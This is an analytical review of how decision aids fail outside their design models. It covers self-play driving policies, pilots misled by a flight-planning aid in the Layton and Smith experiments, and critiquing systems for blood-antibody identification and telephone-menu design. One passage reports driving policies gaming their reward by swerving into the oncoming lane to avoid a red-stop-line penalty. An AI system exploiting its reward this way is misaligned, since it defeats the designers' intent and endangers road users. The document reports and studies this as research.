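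Policies trained by self-play can also fail to learn human habits. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured the problem with replays of recorded traffic. After about 60 years of simulated driving with a very simple reward, their policy caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenarios. The rate fell to about 0.7 per cent when they added a penalty for straying from a second policy fitted to 30 minutes of human driving. Thirty hours of recordings did no better than thirty minutes. The original policy did lack data, but of a particular kind that decades of practice against copies of itself had not supplied. On the 200 hardest scenarios the rate was still 2.1 to 2.8 per cent, although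 some of those collisions were barely avoidable.

### What went wrong in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build on Gigaflow by training two policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. On three sets of CARLA routes, the policies' driving scores ranged from 17 to 30, while Gigaflow's ranged from 92 to 99.

Some of their findings support the shortage view. Their early policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The researchers fixed this by varying the strength of steering and acceleration from car to car during training, without giving the policy those values. The final policies still stopped halfway through some tight turns, perhaps because the Tartu map had few like them. Both networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and they trained on 57 and 630 years of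 driving. More tight turns, larger networks and more training might well help, and the researchers list scale as one of two remedies.

The other option is to build the traffic code into training explicitly, because some failures came from the reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. More training would not obviously correct this, since the manoeuvre avoids the penalty. Gigaflow ran very few red lights with what seems to be a similar reward, and the Tartu team could not explain the difference.

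A related problem was that the map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the team chose not to penalise crossing either. Most of the resulting violations in CARLA were harmless, but in 14 per cent of the 117 violations the team watched, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Broad variety in training helps a system handle a wider range of the conditions that designers vary, but it does much less to make up for a distinction missing from the map or a goal missing from the reward.

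### Whether a rare failure is acceptable

Someone who thinks every finite model is brittle can grant all these gains and reply that a wider envelope still has an edge. By Woods's definition, the aid is just as brittle as before if its performance falls as fast at the new edge as at the old one. A defender of the shortage view can accept this and answer that people accept limits in every tool they use. Doctors prescribe antibiotics even though some patients turn out to be allergic. An aid that collapses at the edge may still be better than no aid if people reach that edge rarely enough.

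Two quantities decide between these positions. Let $r$ be the number of harmful failures per unit of use, such as a kilometre or a patient, and let $c$ be the average cost of one. Leaving aside other benefits such as saved time, the aid does less harm than a person working alone if

$$r_{\text{aid}}\,c_{\text{aid}} < r_{\text{person}}\,c_{\text{person}}.$$

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. If an aid really failed once in 3 million km, it would do more harm than the drivers only if its failures were, on average, more than 3.6 times as harmful as their crashes. They also cite a rate as high as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. At that rate, the threshold would be about 120 times, though the two crash rates may not count the same kinds of crash.

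The severity of failures can change more than their frequency. Cornelisse and colleagues recorded the sudden change in the vehicle's speed in each at-fault collision, a common proxy for injury. Over 10,000 scenarios, the human data cut these collisions from 213 to 62. The number with a change above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from about 50 to about one.

With a decision aid, the failure rate $r$ also depends on the user. If a fraction $p$ of uses produce bad advice and the user catches a fraction $d$ of it, then $r = p(1-d)$. Suppose better training cuts bad advice from one trip in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but after years of good routes drivers catch only half of it, down from 95 per cent. Then $r$ is 1 in 20,000 both before and after. The loss of error-spotting skill that Woods worries about could therefore cancel a tenfold improvement. Whether it does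 has to be tested by studying users, because driving benchmarks can't show it.

The shortage view is easy to defend for a navigation app whose worst mistakes usually waste a few minutes. It is much harder to defend when one failure could be catastrophic. If a failure did as much harm as a thousand ordinary crashes, the aid would have to fail less than once in 829 million km to match the American average. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 2.5 billion km of representative driving without such a failure, which is more than Gigaflow's entire training run.

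## The flight-planning experiments and the case for designing person and aid together

In the early 1990s, Charles Layton and colleagues tested how well professionals catch bad advice by giving 30 airline pilots an aid with a known flaw and watching what they did. The aid was a cooperative problem-solving system for rerouting aircraft in flight. The work was part of Layton's dissertation at Ohio State University, and David Woods was on his committee.

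The usual safeguard against brittleness is to keep a person "in the loop" by having someone with relevant expertise make the final choice. Smith and colleagues (1997) call this the typical "safety valve". The experiments tested whether this safeguard works, and whether that depends on what the computer does before the person decides.

### The Flight Planning Testbed

Airliners rarely fly their original plan exactly. Storms move, runways close and passengers fall ill, so pilots change the route in the air, often with the help of dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. The Flight Planning Testbed was a prototype tool for this job. Smith, Layton and McCoy based it on an analysis of five airline crews at work in a simulator (*Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*). The program, which ran on a Macintosh, imitated the speed and fuel consumption of a Boeing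 757 so that its figures would not clash with what pilots expected (Smith and McCoy, 1991, *Enroute Flight Planning*).

One screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its possible routes and the weather, either as it was or as forecast for an hour ahead. The other screen listed the altitudes, arrival times and remaining fuel for up to four routes, so that pilots could compare them. Ten pilots used each of three versions:

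- **Sketching only.** The pilot clicked on one navigation point after another to draw a route, and the computer filled in the best altitudes, the times and the fuel.
- **Routes on request.** The pilot could also set a maximum for turbulence and for precipitation and ask for the shortest route to a chosen destination within those limits.
- **Automatic suggestion.** The computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. Its default limits were no turbulence and no precipitation. The pilot could change the limits, ask again, or sketch.

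The experiment compares three ways of dividing the work between pilot and computer. It has no unaided group, because even the pilots who only sketched had a computer optimising their altitudes. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about three hours on the study, half of it in training, and thought aloud while solving four cases.

The table shows how many pilots out of ten ended up with the route or direction that the automatic version suggested. The sketching pilots never saw that suggestion.

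| Case | Suggestion | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | A particular route north of the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two storm cells | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In three of the cases, every pilot chose an acceptable plan, whichever version he used. Case 3 was the exception, because Layton and colleagues had picked it to make the computer give bad advice.

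### Case 3

The aircraft left Cheyenne for San Antonio two minutes ago on a summer day. Thunderstorm cells are scattered over a wide area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. The aircraft cannot climb above 33,000 feet, and one of the tallest cells is in its path. The pilot has to go around the weather to the east or the west, and both routes have problems.

The computer's search amounts to a small optimisation problem. Let $L(r)$ be the length of a route $r$, and let $\hat t(s)$ and $\hat p(s)$ be the turbulence and precipitation that the forecast gives for a segment $s$ of that route. The program looks for

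$$\min_r L(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat t(s) \le t_{\max},\;\; \hat p(s) \le p_{\max} \;\text{ for every } s \text{ in } r.$$

With both limits at their default of zero, the program returned a route to the east that ran between two large, severe storm cells and very close to where an intense one was forecast. The route satisfied both limits because the forecast showed clear air in the gap. The model did not represent the chance that the forecast was wrong. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and the two cells could have grown together while the aircraft was on its way. Layton and colleagues describe the flaw as treating forecasts as reality. Of the four kinds of departure, this was a missing variable, and every number the program read was in range.

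When a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and precipitation, the program proposed a better route to the west. The stricter limits, though seemingly more cautious, had produced a more dangerous route. They ruled out the west because of minor forecast discomfort and did not account for the risk of an unforecast storm in the east.

The aid also gave no warning that it had failed, and the bad suggestion appeared on the map just as the good ones had in the first two cases. All the pilots worked through the cases in the same order, so those in the automatic group had received two good suggestions before the bad one. Regular users of a mostly reliable aid are in much the same position, but the fixed order means the experiment can't separate the effect of the bad suggestion from the effect of the good ones before it.

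Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, as did three in the on-request group and one in the sketching-only group.

### Why pilots took the eastern route

The pilots who received an automatic suggestion chose the bad route most often, even though they explored the most. Nine of the ten worked out more than one class of route in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those who could request routes. This on-screen activity is evidence against the explanation that four pilots trusted the computer and stopped thinking.

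Several of them made the same mistake. After seeing the suggested eastern route, they produced a western one for comparison. The turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the western route, and they rejected the route for that reason alone. They had noticed no other candidate, so they chose the eastern route. One of these pilots said in the debriefing that he would have preferred to go west. A pilot in the on-request group found the same turbulence and raised the altitude of that leg to deal with it. He then flew west, knowing he might have to change the plan later.

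The turbulence check was bound to favour the computer's suggestion, because the program had selected the eastern route on the basis of a forecast that showed no turbulence there. Checking an aid's advice against the data that produced it can reveal a calculation error but not unreliable data, so a pilot also had to ask how far to trust the forecast.

Pilots knew how to ask this. Smith and McCoy quote one who said that a pilot looking at a forecast would wonder where it came from and how far to rely on it. They also report that the four pilots in the automatic group called their own choice very poor in the debriefing. By then the researchers had asked them to evaluate all the possible routes, including ones they had not explored, which may have made them reconsider. Even so, these pilots had the knowledge they needed to reject the advice but did not use it when they chose. Woods's description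 of the user as a filter assumes that users bring the ability to tell good advice from bad, but here that ability seems to have varied with the tool.

Case 1 suggests how a tool can have this effect. Every pilot went north of the storm, but six of the ten who sketched stayed farther from it than the computer's route did. They had to choose their route leg by leg, and at one navigation point they had to decide whether to turn south towards the destination. They zoomed in to make that choice, saw how close the southern leg came to the forecast storm, and began to wonder what would happen if the storm moved. Most of the others looked at the finished route on the national map and decided it was fine. Layton and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as too shallow an explanation, because a designer cannot tell from it what to change.

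The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not foresee that this would matter in Case 1. They remark that, in overlooking this, they had unintentionally behaved like the pilots in the automatic group. They conclude that designers must make detailed predictions for particular scenarios and then test those predictions on users.

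### What sketching cost

The automatic version clearly helped in Case 2, so removing it would lose a benefit along with the drawbacks. The storm cell to the south looked smaller, which made a southern detour tempting, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. All ten pilots with the automatic suggestion went north, while four of the ten sketching pilots went south, using about 3 per cent more fuel and taking eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had never opened the wind display.

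Pilots who sketched also had trouble in Case 3. Two of them made six attempts each before settling on a route. Another went all the way round the storm to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route required.

One pilot chose the bad eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. From Pueblo he picked Amarillo as the next point because it was farther from a forecast storm. From Amarillo he picked Wichita Falls, which committed him to the gap between the two severe cells. Choosing one point at a time, he never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He also planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map, although the current map was the relevant one so soon after take-off and showed no storm south of Pueblo. In the debriefing he too said that west was clearly better.

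Case 4 had no right answer. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2 per cent of the fuel, but an isolated storm near Dallas was drifting that way. A third of the pilots thought the added security justified the longer southern route. A pilot who overrides the computer here may have different priorities, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of how well people catch errors.

### How strong the evidence is

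In a longer NASA report on the same pilots, Smith and colleagues state that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it is a ratio of four pilots to one. Suppose the version made no difference, and that five of these twenty pilots would have gone east whichever tool they used. The probability that chance alone puts at least four of the five in the automatic group is

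$$\frac{\binom{10}{4}\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{2352}{15504} \approx 0.15.$$

Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this probability to 0.30, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the two groups that could receive routes from the computer are pooled, the comparison is seven of 20 against one of ten, and the probability is about 0.21. The difference in Case 3 is not statistically significant on either comparison, but this doesn't show that the suggestion had no effect. If the true rates were 40 and 10 per cent, an experiment would need more than 30 pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

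The statistical evidence is much stronger for Case 1, where two sketching pilots and nine in each of the other groups took the computer's exact route. Layton and colleagues report that chance would produce differences that large less than once in 250 experiments. Part of the gap arises because a pilot who draws his own route is unlikely to choose exactly the same points as the computer. Every route in Case 1 was also reasonable. The experiment therefore gives firm evidence that an aid's design changes which plan people choose, but only suggestive evidence that it leads them to choose dangerous plans.

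An earlier count raises a further doubt. When 27 pilots had taken part, Smith and McCoy reported that the bad route had been chosen by four of ten pilots in the automatic group, one of seven who sketched, and none of the nine who could request routes. The published figure for the on-request group is three of ten. That group had grown by only one pilot, so the researchers must have reclassified some choices. Perhaps the early count covered only pilots who later called their own choice poor. The change matters for design because a computer that waits to be asked looks harmless on the early figures, but on the published ones it misleads people almost as often as a computer that volunteers its advice.

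The setting also limits the result. In *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning*, Layton, Smith and colleagues (1992) describe the testbed as a "part-task simulation environment", meaning it reproduces one part of the job. The pilots did not have to fly an aircraft while they planned, which may have made them more careful than they would be in a busy cockpit. They may instead have been less careful, because the storms put them in no danger. The weather in Case 3 came from real data supplied by the National Center for Atmospheric Research, but the researchers selected it for its effect on the program, so the experiment does not show how often such weather occurs.

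### Dispatchers and military planners

The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describe it as identical apart from the participants. They asked, among other things, when computer-generated plans influence dispatchers, for better or worse. In the joint paper, which covers both groups (57 people in all), Smith and colleagues conclude that a suggestion that comes early in a person's own work on a problem can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives. The dispatcher results make it less likely that the effect is limited to pilots. They can't show whether the effect occurs with other kinds of flaw, because the experiment was the same.

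In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder studied a different flaw in a different field, military planning. Their program, also called Weasel, lists ways an enemy might arrange its forces, given assumptions the user can change. Eighteen members of the American armed forces used it on three scenarios, and two evaluators scored the results. In one scenario, Weasel's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy guarded all the approaches.

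Weasel generally improved the planners' work, and average quality did not fall even in the flawed scenario. But a few planners copied the flaw. Hayes and colleagues report five when discussing the order of presentation but three elsewhere, and only one planner made the same omission when working by hand. Three of the five were experts, and the sample contained only five experts in total. Layton and colleagues also found no apparent link between a pilot's experience and his performance. Both samples are small, but neither suggests that expertise alone will protect people from an aid's limitations.

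The Weasel experiment also tested whether the harm comes from seeing suggestions early, in which case people who draft their own solution first should be safer. Four of the five who copied the omission had drafted first, but the numbers are too small to settle the question. Two of the three procedures began with the planner's own draft, so chance alone would put three or four of the five there. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the type of flaw matters, and that a single risky recommendation may be more dangerous than an incomplete list of options. That seems plausible, since a planner can add a missing option to a list without rejecting anything the computer proposed.

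### The person in the loop

Before their results were complete, Smith and McCoy examined the principle of keeping a person in the loop. They imagine a computer that solves every problem perfectly and on time. The principle would be silly with such a machine, so the case for it must rest on the fallibility of designers. Designers may overlook a type of situation or misjudge how the program will respond to it. They may knowingly build an imperfect program because time or technology is limited. Or they may understand the problem but make a mistake in specifying the program.

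But pilots and dispatchers are fallible too, and slower than a computer at producing plans. The principle identifies a decision that designers have to make, but not how to make it. Layton and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the finished experiment. The pilot who sketched a route to Wichita Falls planned poorly even though he had to do the work himself, and the pilots who rejected the western route chose poorly even though they explored alternatives. The researchers call the advice to avoid excessive automation so as to keep people involved "too simplistic". They did not favor full automation of flight planning either, and considered it infeasible with the technology of the time.

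Smith and McCoy propose replacing the principle with a list of questions about each design. What situations can arise, and how likely are they? How will the computer perform in each, and how will different people perform with it? How likely is it that the list of situations is incomplete, and how bad would the consequences be? The answers should together give an expected value for each design.

The experiment's figures can illustrate such a calculation. This example assumes that the observed rates are accurate and that one rerouting problem in 1,000, an invented frequency, resembles Case 3, while the rest resemble Case 2. In Case 2, 40 per cent of sketching pilots lose eight minutes each, so over 10,000 problems the automatic version would save about 530 hours of flying compared with sketching. It would also send three more aircraft between the storm cells. Whether the time saved justifies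 that risk depends on how dangerous the gap is, which the experiment did not measure. The observed rates are also very uncertain. Six of ten pilots in the automatic group avoided the bad route, for example, but with so few pilots the true share could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

Layton and colleagues hoped to avoid the trade-off by changing the design, for instance by adding alerts or showing the best route on each side of a storm. Designers still disagree about whether an aid should recommend anything. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares a system that recommends a decision to pilots in an emergency with one that helps them evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight but makes no recommendations, to avoid biasing them.

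Airline dispatchers now have a tool that routinely makes such suggestions. Aerospace America describes Flyways, a program trained on historical data and dispatchers' past decisions, which proposes new routes and learns from whether the dispatcher accepts them. When a dispatcher dismisses a route, Flyways prompts for the reason, so the dispatcher can point out something its model left out. Acceptance is harder to interpret. In Case 3, four of ten pilots accepted a route that they later condemned, and a program that learned from their choices would have counted all four as approval.

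## How cooperative problem-solving researchers proposed to detect departures

The pilots who accepted the computer's route in Case 3 had enough experience to doubt the forecast, but nothing on the screen prompted them to do so. Layton and colleagues ended their paper with proposals in which either the computer would detect that a suggestion was risky or a better display would help the pilot notice. Members of the same Ohio State group also studied critiquing, in which the person works first and the computer comments on that work. They tested it with laboratory staff who identify antibodies in patients' blood.

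### Alerts and withheld suggestions

Layton and colleagues suggest an alert that warns the pilot when a route might be too close to a developing problem. Alternatively, the program could withhold such a route, making its proposals conservative. Either version needs a rule for "too close", and the data in Case 3 did not supply one. The forecast gave the storms' positions but not their margin of error.

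An estimate of that error is a piece of *metaknowledge*, which is what an aid represents about the limits of its own knowledge. Some invented numbers show how much can depend on it. Suppose the forecast leaves a gap of $w$ nautical miles between two storm cells, and the aircraft needs a gap of at least $c$. The edge of each cell ends up some distance from its forecast position, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the gap will be too narrow is

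$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c-w}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a forecast gap of 60 miles and a required gap of 40, the probability is about 0.2 per cent if $\sigma$ is 5 miles and 17 per cent if it is 15. The map looks the same either way. A program that stored $\sigma$ could warn the pilot whenever $P$ exceeded, say, 1 per cent.

A rule like this might well have caught Case 3, but the researchers could propose it only because they already knew that the program treated forecasts as reality. The rule's own design model also covers only movement in the edges of existing storms, not a new storm that forms inside the gap. An estimate of $\sigma$ from a year of ordinary weather would probably be too small for summer storms in Texas. Layton and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty when they weigh designers' errors against users' errors.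 They include errors about situations that the designer does not know of, "because otherwise the designer could design for them!"

Withholding a route protects a pilot who would have ignored a warning, but it also hides the problem the program found. The program must then propose another route, and in Case 3 its default limits ruled out the sensible western one. With the eastern gap route withheld, it would have offered a longer detour that satisfied those limits, or nothing at all. An alert would have left the eastern route on the screen and given the pilot a reason to look more closely at the storms.

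Layton and colleagues also wanted alerts for important data that the pilot had overlooked, such as the headwinds in Case 2. For these alerts, the designer has to predict the user's mistakes as well as the program's, which the researchers consider the more complicated problem.

### Showing more than one route

Another proposal was for the computer to find the best route on each side of a storm. The pilot would see the best northern route beside the best southern one and would have to examine the data to choose between them. Layton and colleagues speculated that this would lead pilots to ask which route was safer if the forecast was wrong, as many of the sketching pilots had done.

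In Case 3, the program would have needed to relax its limits to do this. The display would then have shown a western route with some turbulence beside an eastern route with none. The comparison would still have left out forecast error. Several pilots in the automatic group made this comparison themselves and still chose the eastern route. Pilots might judge the two routes more evenly if the computer proposed both, but nobody in the experiment used such a display.

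The paper also suggests a map that dims every airway with more than light turbulence, so that pilots can see which airways remain. Such a map could have made Case 3 worse, because it might have dimmed part of the good western route while leaving the gap between the storms at full brightness.

Layton and colleagues also warn that users shown a set of options may fixate on it and overlook a better solution that the computer missed, or fail to notice that one of the computer's solutions is poor. The military planners who copied an omission from Weasel's list made this kind of mistake. Keeping the sketching tool would let pilots explore routes outside the set, though they would have to think of doing so.

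A display can also make clear what the advice is based on. Some pilots in Case 3 apparently did not realise they were looking at the forecast map rather than the current one. Layton and colleagues conclude that a display must make the status of the data highly salient, not merely show it. They suggest choosing fewer displays and combining related information, such as precipitation and turbulence at different altitudes, rather than simply adding data. Several of their pilots could not read the strength or direction of the wind from a standard wind chart, so another chart would not have helped them.

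Designers can label only the assumptions they know they have made, but they can list everything the program takes into account, because that list is finite. For the flight planner's route search, the list would include distance, forecast turbulence and forecast precipitation. A pilot who read it might notice that it omits forecast error, much as McCarthy noticed that no variable in MYCIN stood for death. This works only if the reader has time to read the list and knows enough to see what is missing.

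Layton and colleagues also suggest that the flight crew and the dispatcher check each other's proposed routes. A dispatcher who has just spoken to another flight in the area could catch a storm that wasn't in the forecast. But if both rely on the same forecast, they may overlook the same problem.

### Computers that comment on a person's work

Unlike all these designs, in which the computer proposes the route, critiquing leaves the first attempt to the person. DRDC, Canada's defence research agency, describes critiquing systems, or critics, as programs that take a problem and the user's partial or final solution and return a critique of that solution. Because critics can work with limited knowledge, DRDC considers them well suited to open-ended fields where building in complete knowledge is impractical, and to users who do not want to give up the decision. A spelling checker, for example,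 can flag a misspelt word without being able to write the document.

The computer scientist Gerhard Fischer and his colleagues developed critics for design work. Sumner, Bonnardel and Kallak (1997), in *The Cognitive Ergonomics of Knowledge-Based Design Support Systems*, describe one for people who design telephone menus, such as "press 1 to hear messages". The designer arranges menus and buttons in a flow chart, and the program checks the chart against rules. For instance, a menu should not have too many options, and its keys should run in ascending order without gaps. When the chart breaks a rule, the program shows a short message in a separate window. The designer can read the reasons for the rule, change the chart, ignore the message, or write down why the rule should not apply.

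Deciding when a critic should comment is difficult. In *Embedding Computer-Based Critics in the Contexts of Design*, Fischer, Nakakoji and colleagues (1993) distinguish active critics, which check the work continuously, from passive critics, which wait for the user to request a check. They report a study in which people often asked a passive critic for comments only when they thought the design was complete, by which time repairing it was impractical. An active critic can prevent this, but it also starts influencing the person earlier. If the person is valuable because they notice things the program leaves out, that is a reason to let them finish a first draft undisturbed.

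Sumner and colleagues let designers choose whether the program checked each button as they placed it, checked a menu when they moved on to the next one, or waited for a request. They then watched four professional designers use it for 90 minutes each to extend an existing voice-messaging product. The program sent 15 messages to the least experienced designer and three to the most experienced.

All four designers began to anticipate the messages. One said, "I know I'm going to get dinged here." Sometimes they changed the design to avoid an expected message. The researchers had assumed that designers would evaluate their own work independently and then read the program's comments. Instead, the designers were also checking their work for what they thought the program would flag. The researchers considered whether the instruction to think aloud had caused this, but doubted it, partly because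 others had seen similar behaviour. Students using an earlier coaching program for algebra had enjoyed writing wrong expressions on purpose to make the coach appear.

Designers also missed some messages because they had covered the message window or dragged it off the screen to make room for their growing flow charts. The researchers therefore suggested marking the affected part of the chart. The same advice would apply to a storm alert, which a pilot is more likely to notice on the route than in a separate list.

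### The Antibody Identification Assistant

The Ohio State group's critic, the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA), helps technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood, a task in which mistakes can be fatal. After a transfusion or a pregnancy, a person may have antibodies against antigens, surface markers on other people's red blood cells. If donated cells carry the matching antigen, the antibodies can destroy them. A technologist tests for these antibodies by mixing the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose antigens are known.

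The following example is much smaller than a real test panel. K, E and Fya are antigens, and a plus sign means the cells carry the antigen.

| Cells | K | E | Fya | Reaction with the patient's serum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | + | Yes |
| 2 | − | + | − | No |
| 3 | − | − | + | No |
| 4 | + | − | − | Yes |

The cells in sample 2 carry E and do not react, so the technologist crosses out an antibody against E. Sample 3 seems to exclude an antibody against Fya in the same way. That leaves an antibody against K, which explains both reactions.

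This conclusion could still be wrong. People who inherit Fya from only one parent have less of it on their cells than people who inherit it from both, and a weak antibody may not react visibly with the smaller amount. If sample 3 came from such a person, the patient might have antibodies against both K and Fya. The antibody against K would explain the reaction in sample 1 and hide the antibody against Fya. *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor*, which its journal put online in 2020, reports that many students and laboratory staff have serious difficulty with weak or multiple antibodies.

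A critic for this task looks for several kinds of error. The technologist may cross out an antibody on weak evidence, or fail to cross out one that the reactions clearly exclude. The technologist may also stop before dealing with every candidate, or give an answer that leaves a reaction unexplained. The computer can flag weak evidence as soon as the technologist crosses out the Fya antibody, but it can check whether an answer explains every reaction only after the technologist gives one.

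Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (1996), compared two roles for the computer in a pilot study of 32 certified technologists. In one design, the computer completed subtasks when the technologist asked it to. In the other, the technologist did the analysis while the computer monitored and critiqued their work. The design that completed subtasks led to 29 per cent more errors.

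Like the choices of the on-request group in Case 3, this result suggests that giving help only when the user asks for it is risky. One plausible explanation is that technologists who let the computer cross out antibodies do not examine the samples closely enough to notice that one of them is weak evidence. However, the study compared two kinds of aid, so it does not show that a critic is better than no aid.

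In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave four cases to two groups of medical technologists, one using the critic and the other without decision support. The group with the critic had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate across the four cases. If the critic had made no difference, a difference this large would have occurred less than once in 200,000 experiments. This is far stronger statistical evidence than the flight-planning study provides for Case 3.

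We can infer from the probability that the critic very likely had an effect, but not how large the effect was. The probability also combines all four cases, so a critic that prevented many errors on three cases could still produce an excellent total if it caused a few on a case beyond its knowledge. That case is the most informative one for a study of brittleness, and it needs its own misdiagnosis rates with and without the critic.

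### What a disagreement can reveal

A critic's rules are also a design model, as finite as the rules of an aid that proposes complete plans. Suppose the route planner becomes a critic that messages the driver if it finds a faster route than the one the driver picked. The underpass has flooded, but the program can't account for this because its map has no entry for water.

If the driver knows about the flood and takes the bridge, a message appears because the underpass route is six minutes faster. The disagreement suggests that the driver and the program are using different information. The message is most useful if it includes the basis for the program's choice, such as the assumption that the underpass is open, because the driver can then see what information the program lacks. If the driver has not heard about the flood and chooses the underpass, no message appears. The driver may take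 this as confirmation, although the program has checked only the travel time.

The critic does not detect the flood in either situation. Its advantage over an ordinary route planner is that a driver who knows about the flood makes a plan before seeing the computer's preference. Designers could also have the program list what it checked, so that nobody mistakes its silence for a successful test when it had no rule to apply.

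The danger is that a driver who was right will give in. This seems more likely when the driver's evidence is vague, such as a neighbour's remark about water somewhere near the station. Let $p$ be the share of cases that involve a departure. In ordinary cases, people working alone make errors at a rate $e$, and the critic gets them to correct a fraction $c$ of these. In a departure, a person alone is right with probability $q$, and the critic talks a person who is right into an error with probability $y$. If the critic does no other good or harm, it reduces the total number of errors when

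$$(1-p)\,e\,c > p\,q\,y.$$

Suppose that 1 per cent of cases are departures, people err in 10 per cent of ordinary cases, and the critic corrects half of those errors. In departures, people are initially right 80 per cent of the time, but they give in to the critic in 30 per cent of those cases. Over 10,000 cases, the critic prevents 495 errors and causes 24. That is an improvement unless the errors it causes are, on average, more than about 20 times as harmful as those it prevents. These figures are invented, but they show how a critic can prevent far more errors than it causes and still make people worse at handling departures.

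The tendency to give in probably depends on expertise. In the telephone-menu study, the program checked designs against the company's interface guidelines and for consistency with existing products. Many of those products predated the guidelines, so a design often could not satisfy both. The screen labelled consistency as priority 1, though the researchers told the designers that this affected only the order of the messages. The two less experienced designers still seemed to avoid triggering top-priority messages, even when that did not make sense. The two most experienced designers were more willing to break a rule, and they wrote down why for four of the five rules they broke. Sumner and colleagues studied only four people and did not measure the quality of the finished designs, so they could not tell whether giving in made the menus worse.

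The best example of a useful conflict came from an experienced designer who needed a fifth option on a menu when the guideline allowed four, so a message was sure to appear. The designer concluded that the guideline was good and the requirements were the problem, and decided to ask the marketing unit to drop one of the features, an option to print old documents. The program had no rule about which features customers needed, but its limit on menu length led someone with wider knowledge to question the task itself. The less experienced designers considered such conflicts only briefly.

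Sumner and colleagues proposed showing whose interests each set of rules represented. A "user consultant" would recommend menus that are easy for newcomers, and a "marketing consultant" would recommend consistency with older products. A designer could then see that the two goals conflicted and that neither message was simply a correction. This would help only with goals that someone had put into the program.

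Designers' written reasons for breaking a rule could help the people who maintain it. If ten designers give the same reason, the rule probably has an exception that its writers overlooked. But the program in this study annoyed experienced designers by repeating messages after they had explained their decisions. The designers expected that giving a reason would turn off the rule for that menu, but the program could only turn it off everywhere or leave it on. Repeating an objection that users have already answered gives them a reason to stop reading the aid's messages.

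A critic may also reduce the loss of skill that Woods worried about when a computer does the work, because people keep practising the whole task. The less experienced menu designers anticipated only messages they had already seen during the session, which suggests they were learning the rules as they went. The Ohio State group also adapted AIDA into a tutor for medical technology students. Such practice can make people better at what the program covers, but they still need to learn from teachers, colleagues or patients to recognise a case that its rules leave out.

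Philip Smith, who worked on both the flight-planning and antibody studies, later returned to the subject. His *Personal favorites from our work at OSU* lists a 2018 chapter, *Making brittle technologies useful*, and two papers with Baumann on automation's unintended effects on its users. The first paper, from 2019, concerns degraded operations in NextGen, the American programme to modernise air traffic control. When equipment fails, the departure from the design model may be easy to detect, because a lost radar feed can set off an alarm. The controllers must then work without the automation, possibly after years of relying on it.

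## Whether failure outside the model must be sudden and silent

A failure can be sudden without being silent, as when a lost radar feed sets off an alarm. The conclusion of the argument that every finite model leaves an aid brittle is that failure is both sudden and silent. "Sudden" can also mean different things. Performance might drop sharply between two nearly identical situations or from one day to the next, or a single use might go disastrously wrong although the average result is only slightly worse.

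### A storm gap in numbers

An invented version of Case 3 from the flight-planning experiment shows how these meanings differ. A planner calculates a cost of 100 for an eastern route and 110 for a western one. The eastern route runs between two storms. The gap between them closes with probability $p$, forcing a detour that adds 300. The planner's model leaves out $p$, so it always recommends the eastern route.

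The expected cost of the eastern route is $100 + 300p$, which is below the western route's 110 only while $p$ is less than 1/30. Above that, following the advice costs a pilot $300p - 10$ more on average than flying west.

| Chance that the gap closes | Cost shown for east | Expected cost of east | Average loss from following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | None (east saves 10) |
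| 1/30 | 100 | 110 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 130 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 160 | 50 |

Expected cost changes gradually between neighbouring situations. Each extra percentage point of risk adds 3, both before and after east stops being the better choice. The change is much more abrupt for a single flight, which costs either 100 or 400 and never 160. How fast the average loss grows over time depends on the weather. If $p$ rises slowly over a month, so does the average loss, but if a front raises $p$ from 1 to 20 per cent within an hour, the whole increase in average loss happens within that hour.

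The screen shows 100 for the eastern route throughout, because none of the planner's inputs depend on $p$. By contrast, MYCIN failed abruptly on new bacteria, going from usable advice to none, but the user could see the failure.

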